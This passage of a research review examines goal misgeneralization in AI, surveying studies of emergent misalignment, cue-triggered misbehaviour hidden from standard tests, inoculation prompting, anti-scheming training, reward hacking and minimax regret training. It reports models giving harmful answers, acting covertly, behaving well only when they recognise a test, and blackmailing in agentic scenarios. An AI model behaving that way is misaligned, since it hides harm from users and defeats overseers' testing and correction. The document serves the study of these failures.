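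Another experiment used years as labels. Each character answered questions up to its cutoff year, which was 2024, 2025 or 2026, and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions moved the model to the 2025 character, and then training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 character, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A company that regularly retrained such a model on its latest tasks would fix past failures without preventing the next one.

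These are clear cases of a learned context rule. The model could answer the questions and had no wrong goal that it pursued in every context. But Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model to follow this rule using explicit labels, and none of their characters answered 2027 questions. The experiments prove that training can produce this failure, but they don't show that ordinary training does.

### Emergent misalignment

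Mishra and colleagues' training data contained no wrong answers. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples of one kind also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and others discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way.

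The 20% figure is misleadingly high. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that those researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences. One begins by saying what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A model fine-tuned on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it with both random seeds. (An open model is one whose weights anyone can download.)

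They also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the new skill and avoided the broad misalignment. Stopping early did not work for the 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, which all became misaligned. None could keep 90% of the new skill without the misalignment.

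Emergent misalignment differs from the failure in *CoinRun* because the fine-tuning data reward something nobody wants in a deployed assistant. It is surprising because the model also behaves harmfully on topics that are not in the data. The model still gives good answers to most questions, which a model with a stable malicious goal would probably not do unless it was hiding the goal.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destabilises the model's usual character and doesn't give it a coherent new one. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most could also no longer tell their own summaries of news articles from another model's. These results support the inconsistency explanation, though a model could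 be confused about its name and still pursue a steady aim.

GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code was an exception. It described itself normally until the researchers asked it to reply as a Python string, the format that programming language uses for text, so its behavior looks more like a rule that depends on context.

### When the test lacks the cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for such rules systematically. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

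Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations gave a stronger result, hiding the misalignment from the standard test without removing much of it. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under that test. When the system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Reducing the share of insecure code to 20% only lowered this rate to 22.3%.

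We would expect this if training favours whatever rule fits the data. A model trained only on insecure code can fit that data by behaving badly everywhere. Once the data also include good conversations, that rule no longer fits, but "behave badly when the request looks like code" does. It is still puzzling that a cue can trigger such broad bad behaviour, since a request for a Python string can bring out extreme opinions as well as insecure code.

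Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing the two. After GPT-4o was trained on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, its rate under the coding prompt was only 0.41%. That was still about ten times its rate without the prompt, but the later training had removed nearly all of the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues describe a larger gap that MacDiarmid and others (2025) found in a more realistic setting at Anthropic. The models had learned to hack rewards during reinforcement learning and become more broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then gave them safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Misalignment fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests, where a model carries out a task instead of just answering a question.

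The chat training was equally consistent with two rules, "behave well" and "behave well in chat". The agentic tests suggested that the models had learned something closer to the narrower rule, but the safety training may also have had a weaker effect on situations further from its examples. Either way, a developer who tested the models only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

### Training that carries over

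Some training affects a model's behaviour in situations outside the training examples. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected. For example, if the system prompt tells the model to be malicious, the model is following instructions when it writes insecure code, so training on that code is less likely to make it malicious in general. Developers remove the instruction before release. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Tan and others (2025) used this method to reduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. MacDiarmid and others reported a reduction of 75% to 90% in their reinforcement-learning experiments, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models.

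But the instruction can itself become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that each fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model for its name in the format of those 90 examples, it said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The new models almost never gave that name without a system prompt but nearly always did with the training prompt. Some also gave it when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The models had apparently learned to react to the instruction's wording rather than its meaning.

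The method seems to work better under conditions closer to Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the model had written the wrong answers itself, the inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 11.6% of its responses, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that came with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Part of that drop had another cause, since the rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the answers.

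Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, a harmless subject that nevertheless causes emergent misalignment, and mixed in the model's own answers to questions about itself. Adding these answers reduced misalignment more than inoculation did, although it required 50% more training examples. Using both methods worked best and also weakened the effect of prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt.

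They also tried repairing the model. Its average misalignment score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 after training on 2,000 examples of either correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge or recognising its own writing. That such different data all helped suggests that the model was still capable of its original good behaviour and needed little training to return to it. But none of the tests in this experiment resembled the fine-tuning data, so the model may still have been misaligned when a prompt contained a cue from that data.

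In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training models not to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert action, then tested them in situations outside the training set. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on goals can carry over to new situations, but it is hard to interpret because the models also became better at recognising tests. They may have learned to behave well when they recognise a test rather than learned the intended goal.

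### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

If developers can't test every situation, it would help to predict how far a behaviour will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. They used the probit scale that Miller and colleagues had used for image classifiers and found the same kind of line:

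Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the share of unsafe answers on the subject the model was trained on, and p_new is the share on another subject. For models trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, a single line accounted for 97% of the variation across all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so a developer who used these settings to reduce the spread of unsafe answers to other subjects would also weaken what the model had learned about the original subject.

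Restricting which layers could change had a different effect. For the same two subjects, the slope β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If the unsafe rate on medical questions rose from 50% to 84.1%, one unit on the probit scale, an unsafe rate of 30.9% on home repair questions would rise to about 55% with a slope of 0.63 and to about 45% with a slope of 0.37.

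A shallower line means that the behaviour depends more on the subject, so training only the last layers brings the model closer to a context rule. This is useful if the developer knows what the fine-tuning data contain. If the data are bad and the developer does not know it, this dependence may make the harm harder to find.

The predictions are also less reliable than the fitted lines suggest. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the line typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe behaviour, compared with 94% for flattery. Models flattered users on new subjects about as often as on the subject in the training data.

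### What happens as models grow

Researchers have to give models of several sizes the same training to see what effect size has. Such experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the training rewards.

When the training data teach harmful behaviour, larger models often spread it further. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how much lower models scored on a ten-point alignment scale after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. These are the five open models in which they found an effect with at least one seed:

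| Model | Parameters (billions) | Loss of alignment, first seed | Loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect. The correlation between model size and loss of alignment was 0.67 across all 13 models trained on insecure code, including GPT-4o, and 0.90 across the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice.

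The pattern is strong, but size may not be its only cause. The two DeepSeek models are equally large, yet the chat version lost much more alignment than the base version, which has had only pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment generally lost more of it. DeepSeek-V3.1 also learned the task unusually quickly, so it spent most of its 40 steps training on something it could already do. If misalignment comes from training for too long, faster learning may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

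The harm also appears in smaller models. Mukherjee and colleagues produced it with unsafe advice in models with 7 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and others that found a slight but statistically insignificant trend in the opposite direction among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained repeatedly on their own output. Across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase in misalignment grew steadily with model size. The smallest models were already more willing to comply with harmful requests, which left them less room to get worse. The paper attributes the trend to larger models responding more strongly to the cue in the prompt that drives this training, in which case greater capability would make the problem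 worse.

Size can also help. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the reward was correct but fitted both solving the problem and choosing A. Their judge model found the following shares of answers in which the reasoning was right and the choice was wrong:

| Model | After varied positions | After answers always at A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11.4% | 42.7% |
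| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2% | 29.1% |

At first, the failure becomes more common as models get better at mathematics, because a model has to solve the problem before it can ignore the solution. The argument about scale predicts this initial shift from capability failures to goal failures. But the two largest Qwen models still mostly solved the problems and chose the right option.

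Barzdukas and colleagues' formula suggests a possible reason. Always choosing A earns a reward of 1, while solving the problems earns a reward equal to the model's accuracy. If a model solves 60% of the problems, the shortcut earns 0.4 more. If it solves 98%, the shortcut earns only 0.02 more, so training would do little to reinforce it. Competence would then help preserve the intended goal, at least when the shortcut's main advantage is avoiding mistakes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Llama 3.1-8B is a reason not to rely on it, since its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Larger size didn't help in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment either. A version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters lost all its accuracy on the other label, as the small one had.

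None of these experiments varied pretraining data separately from the number of parameters, so they don't establish whether the results in larger models come from their size or from the broader pretraining data they usually have.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Larger models might also fail more erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper led by researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

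error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more erratic on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Task difficulty does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same task were also more erratic than shorter ones, although they succeeded about as often.

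Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed about as erratic or became more so on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This conclusion depends on treating bias as a sign of a wrong goal, but bias and a wrong goal are not the same thing. Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass a single test, and each attempt passes with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p.

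| Share of attempts that pass | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

A model that always fails has no variance in its results, whether it lacks the skill or pursues a different goal. A model that improves looks more incoherent even if its goal has not changed. This effect does not explain all of Hägele and colleagues' results, because real programming tasks have several tests and they used other formulas for multiple-choice questions. It also can't explain the difference between long and short attempts that succeed equally often. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high incoherence score as evidence of a good goal, or a low one as evidence of a bad goal.

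The measure also wouldn't reveal a rule that makes a model's behavior depend on context. The GPT-4o model that learned to poison fish recipes could give consistent answers to every prompt and still behave differently when someone mentioned the sea.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned where to go before they learned to get there consistently. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about scale. But every training example led to the same destination, which made the goal fairly clear. The goal was less clear in *CoinRun*, where the training data fitted two goals and the agents became very good at reaching one of them.

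Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that if an objective were wrong, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as larger models eliminated their other errors. Their results are good evidence that scale does not make models consistent on hard tasks, but they don't show that scale gives models the right goal when training has rewarded the wrong one or was compatible with several.

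## Whether the distinction gave distribution-shift research a new purpose

In 2020, distribution-shift researchers mostly studied loss of accuracy, and pretraining soon recovered much of it. If larger models can still learn the wrong goal when training is consistent with more than one, these researchers have a problem that scaling will not solve. The distinction between capability robustness and goal robustness could have given the field a new purpose by attracting funding, by giving its methods a new use, or by leading to results that larger models would not have produced on their own. The evidence is strongest for funding and weakest for results.

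### Two calls for proposals

In 2021, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years for projects on making AI systems try to do what their designers intended. It was worried that training on human feedback could fail in four ways: people might be unable to judge complex behaviour, the system might deceive them, it might behave well in training so that it would be deployed, or it might show "competent misgeneralization", an earlier name for goal misgeneralization.

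In the part of the call on measuring risks, the foundation accepted that larger models usually did better off-distribution, and that pretraining often closed much of the robustness gap if the pretraining data resembled the new data. It had three reasons for funding more work anyway. Extreme or very novel situations might resemble nothing in the pretraining data. Some early evidence suggested that larger models did worse on certain shifts. And most benchmarks tested single classifications, while the largest risks came from complex, coherent behaviour.

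The foundation therefore asked for realistic shifts that pretraining data did not cover, or on which larger models did worse, preferably in systems that generate text or images or control a robot. It also wanted to know why models follow proxies, for instance whether gradient descent tends to produce quick fixes for an error rather than remove its root cause.

Only the point about coherent behaviour depends on the distinction. The other two would hold even if models just became incompetent in new situations. But the foundation was also looking for risks that get worse as capabilities improve. Ordinary losses of accuracy seldom meet that criterion, because scale tends to reduce them, whereas a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more skilful. The distinction therefore helped the foundation decide which research on distribution shift was worth funding.

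Schmidt Sciences, another foundation, set out its priorities for 2026 in *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. Its grants were larger, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million or more. Its first aim was to find out why, despite developers' safety measures, models still learn "effective goals" that fail under distribution shift, pressure or long interaction. Schmidt Sciences defines a goal as what a system reliably steers towards across contexts, as revealed by its behaviour under pressure or distribution shift. Under this definition, researchers can use distribution shift to find out what a system's goal is, as well as treating it as a source of danger.

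Schmidt Sciences, the later funder, is also less certain that the distinction always applies. Behaviour that looks goal-directed may come from a rule of thumb, a proxy feature or a role suggested by the prompt, so the funder asks when "goal" is the right concept for predicting what a system will do, and what signs would distinguish goal misgeneralization from error, confusion or brittle generalization. By 2026 the concept, which in 2021 was mainly a reason for doing research, had become a subject of research itself.

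The two calls show that the distinction gave funders a reason to support work on distribution shift, but not what researchers did with the money. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) warns that researchers have an incentive to present ordinary capabilities work as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. Schmidt Sciences guards against a related problem by treating a proposed benchmark as uncompetitive unless the applicant can credibly argue that it is valid, for example that it measures the intended property.

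### Training on the situations that separate two goals

Minimax regret training is the clearest case of an existing method gaining a new use. Its developers had promoted it as a way to learn from less experience and to make agents competent in more situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* applies it to the problem of agents pursuing the wrong goal in new situations.

An agent trains on many levels of a game, such as mazes with different layouts. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a constant C. If the intended goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner, a level with the cheese in the corner doesn't separate the two goals, but a level with the cheese elsewhere usually does. A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is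 an increase in the share of distinguishing levels, from α in training to β in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0 and matters most when β is close to 1.

Standard training draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average return. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on every level that isn't distinguishing, so if returns lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most α on average. Real training doesn't find the perfect policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, always going to the corner is good enough. The paper's first theorem states that training can then produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than βC in deployment.

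For example, suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5. The mouse loses at most 0.01 in training, which is too little for training to rule it out, but it loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen.

Minimax regret training replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the return it misses there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

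Here V is the expected return on the intended goal. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent has the most regret, and the agent trains to reduce it. If the mouse ignores cheese worth 1 in some mazes, its regret in them is 1 whether they make up half of the training distribution or a millionth of it. The adversary therefore keeps choosing these mazes until the mouse goes to the cheese.

The second theorem follows from this. If the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy would have no regret on any level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one found in deployment.

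A practical adversary can't examine every level, so one version samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the most regret for further training. A more advanced version, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to these levels and tests the results. Both require the best possible return on each level, which can be estimated simply as the highest return the agent has ever had on it. The experiments also included an exact calculation, which was possible because the mazes were small.

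The experiments used three grid games. The proxy was the corner in one, a dish that usually held the cheese in another, and the keys in the third, a version of Keys and Chests. The experiments varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard training | needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game |
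| All the regret-based methods, corner game | learned the intended goal with 1% |
| ACCEL with exact regret | remained robust in all three games, even with 0.001% |

In *CoinRun*, displaced coins in just 2% of levels had already helped standard training a great deal.

The regret estimate was the main weakness. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the simple estimate did worse than standard training. For example, an agent might be able to open three chests in a level but have only ever opened one because it is busy collecting keys. Its best result so far equals its usual result, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary discards the level, although the true regret is two chests.

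The adversary also has to find the distinguishing levels. If α is zero, a method that only replays sampled levels has none of them to replay. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its random changes can create them. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. This is easy to ensure when the goal is to reach the cheese, but for a language model, people would have to judge its answers correctly in the unusual cases the adversary found.

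It is unclear whether scale alone would have solved the problem. More training can reduce ε, and if ε falls below α, the first theorem no longer guarantees that a misdirected policy is good enough. In the dish game, standard training became slightly more robust when run for much longer. But if α is zero, even perfect training doesn't determine which goal the policy learns. The paper also suggests that more capable systems would make better adversaries, in which case scale would help this method rather than replace it. These results are about small mazes and don't establish that the method would work for a language model.

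### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A 2026 research agenda draws on another part of the older field, the detection of off-distribution inputs. Its premise is that no training set can cover every situation, and that the training data doesn't determine what to do in some new ones. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on worktops that held only mugs and ingredients. If a vase is on the worktop one day, the robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would matter. The agenda proposes that the robot should recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, then ask for help or do something safe.

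Amodei and colleagues had already wanted systems to detect when they were performing badly. The new agenda extends this idea to systems that perform skilfully but may have the wrong goal. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Trinh and others (2024) studied agents that can ask an expert for the best action, at a penalty. In tests on *CoinRun* and a maze, sophisticated detection methods failed to identify the shift. A simple rule of asking for help after a while on an unsolved level worked better.

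The older question applied to goals too, but the older tools did not carry over, probably because the coin, the wall and the obstacles all looked normal and only their arrangement was new. The agent may not be uncertain either, since a mouse that has learned to go to the corner can be just as confident in its next move when the cheese is somewhere else. Help was also easy to get in the experiment, because the expert was an agent trained on the test levels. Developers of a real system would have to find someone who knew the right action in situations they had not foreseen.

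Other parts of the agenda depend less on the distinction. One project proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can approach the performance of a human or machine mentor while asking for help less and less often, even where some mistakes are irreversible. Most earlier guarantees assumed that the agent could recover from any error. Another project added a sentence to the prompts of language-model agents, saying they could quit and should if they couldn't rule out harm. Safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

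Stopping is useful whether an agent is confused or pursuing the wrong goal, so these projects would make sense even to someone who rejected the distinction. They help less against an agent that hides its goals, since it could also misreport its uncertainty. The agenda treats caution as part of training and doesn't offer it as a way to catch such an agent after release.

### What language-model researchers borrowed

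Some recent experiments on language models use the older methods. Mukherjee and colleagues use probit plots, and Sun and Troitskii remove spurious features.

In other cases the experiments have similar designs. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, option A played the same role as the end of the level in *CoinRun*. Dubiński and colleagues' question about a fishing trip tested whether the model relied on a learned cue, much as a photograph of a cow on a beach does.

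The remedies have less in common. Inoculation prompting has no obvious equivalent for an image classifier because it relies on a model's ability to follow instructions. Training on good examples after bad ones is closer to the earlier work with small sets of edited photographs. The older field seems to have contributed more to how researchers test language models than to how they repair them.

### Testing what scale solves

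If the distinction leads to results that scale would not have produced, there should be some measure of goal robustness that doesn't simply rise with general capability. Ren and colleagues developed a way to check this for any safety test. They gave 26 chat models, all since superseded, 12 capability tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of its test scores that varied most between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet as the capability score.

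| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | recognising photographs that an earlier network got wrong | 0.98 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

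Higher scores mean better or safer behaviour on every test. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the first three safety tests correlated at least that strongly with general capability.

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers rely on scale to improve properties of this kind and study the flaws that will remain or get worse. The result for ImageNet-A supports the view that ordinary robustness to natural images no longer needed a separate research programme. The results for the last two tests suggest that some undesirable behaviour doesn't disappear as models become more capable. The difference between ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI also resembles the difference between knowing what people value and acting on it.

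Yet Ren and colleagues list the distinction between capability and goal misgeneralization among "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research. They object to choosing research topics by verbal reasoning, because equally plausible arguments can support opposite conclusions. They found that the usual tests of alignment with human preferences mostly measured capability, and called many of the supposed differences "distinctions without a difference". This is a fair criticism of tests such as MT-Bench, but it doesn't refute the distinction between capability and goal misgeneralization, because MT-Bench doesn't compare a model's goal before and after a shift. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if the dangerous cases do persist as models improve, the existing alignment tests fail to capture them.

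### Why one score cannot separate skill from goal

A correlation with capability is also hard to interpret, because most tests of behaviour require skill. Suppose an agent has the skill to complete a task with probability s, and independently pursues the intended goal with probability g. In a game like *CoinRun*, it gets the coin with probability sg. In a test of harmful requests, let g be the probability that it refuses. It completes a harmful task with probability s(1 − g), and its safety score is 1 − s(1 − g). Now let the skill improve while g stays at 0.5:

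| Score | Skill of 0.3 | Skill of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the intended goal | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Avoiding a harmful result | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The first score rises with capability and the second falls, even though the agent's goals stay the same. A correlation between scale and either score therefore doesn't prove that scale makes goals better or worse. To estimate g, researchers also have to measure s, as Langosco and colleagues did when they counted the agents that died separately from those that ran past the coin.

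Real tests have this problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They point out that AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that take several steps, counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of 18 models, but we can't tell from the score whether that reflects good refusals or poor execution.

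They also compared the models' combined score on two tests of knowledge and reasoning with how the models behaved as agents. The score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added 19 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, and it was close to zero among the added models alone, so the evidence that competence and conduct diverge is weaker than it first appeared. The uncertainty is large enough that even this change could be due to chance. An earlier apparent trade-off between two safety tests had disappeared in the same way, with the correlation going from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18.

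A model's developer seemed to matter more than its general knowledge. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the combined score, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on blackmail and leaks, and more than half for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). These figures are rough because each developer contributed only a few models. They fit the idea that such behaviour depends on training choices, which scale alone doesn't determine.

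The adjustment resembles effective robustness because it removes the part of a model's safety score that can be predicted from its general capability. It works only if capability is measured well, and tests of knowledge and reasoning may miss the planning and tool use that an agent relies on to act.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, gives further reason for caution. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on capability tests than to one another. One question from a bias test describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may answer "the man" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across models, accuracy on this test was more closely related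 to accuracy on reasoning tests than to accuracy on other bias tests.

The way a test is scored can also affect the result. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using a language model as the judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were an encouraging exception. Their rankings were strongly opposed, as we would expect if some models are more cautious than others. Using both tests can expose a model that looks safe because it refuses too much.

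Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so a strong correlation doesn't prove that a safety test measures only general ability. None of these three comparisons tracks a model's goal from familiar situations to new ones. They show that many safety scores are poor evidence about goals, but not how goal robustness changes with scale. A suitable test would need three features of the best game experiments: a shift that separates the goal from a proxy, a separate check on skill, and models that differ in size but not in training.

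### Other explanations for the revival

Research on distribution shift might have revived without the distinction. Deployed language models flatter people, deceive them and game their instructions, and Schmidt Sciences cites these failures as reasons for its programme. Emergent misalignment is alarming even if no one calls it a failure of goals. Even without Mikulik's note, a funder in 2026 would probably have wanted to know why safety training fails in new situations.

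The timing suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The 2021 call came before most of these observations, and its evidence for competent misgeneralization came from an early version of Langosco and colleagues' experiments with games. Some failures in language models, such as repeating common human misconceptions, were already known at the time. The most plausible account is that the distinction prompted some of the work earlier and shaped its questions, and that failures in real products later convinced many more people that the work mattered.

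One might also object that "distribution shift" now refers to a different subject. Koh and colleagues studied whether a tumour detector stayed accurate at another hospital, where each slide had a correct label. Schmidt Sciences is interested in what a system will try to do under shifts such as access to new tools and stronger optimization pressure. The failure of standard detectors on *CoinRun* suggests that the subject has changed. Minimax regret training is the best evidence of continuity, because the same algorithm serves both the old purpose and the new one, though for the new one researchers had to build new levels and measure which goal the agents pursued in them.

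The most important objection in practice is that goal failures are really faults of specification or oversight. Krakovna and colleagues' broad definition of specification supports this view. Minimax regret training still needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels, and someone has to tell the coffee robot about the vase. In both cases, people have to supply information that was missing from training.

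Open Philanthropy treated competent misgeneralization as a separate problem from faulty reward signals, since it can occur even when the signals are good and plentiful. Schmidt Sciences expects the two problems to occur together, because developers specify imperfect proxies and also leave open choices that models then make in unintended ways. Separating them can still help, as InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting illustrates. Better instructions to the raters would have helped only if the ratings were at fault. If the problem was a gap in the training questions, someone would first have had to work out which questions were missing.
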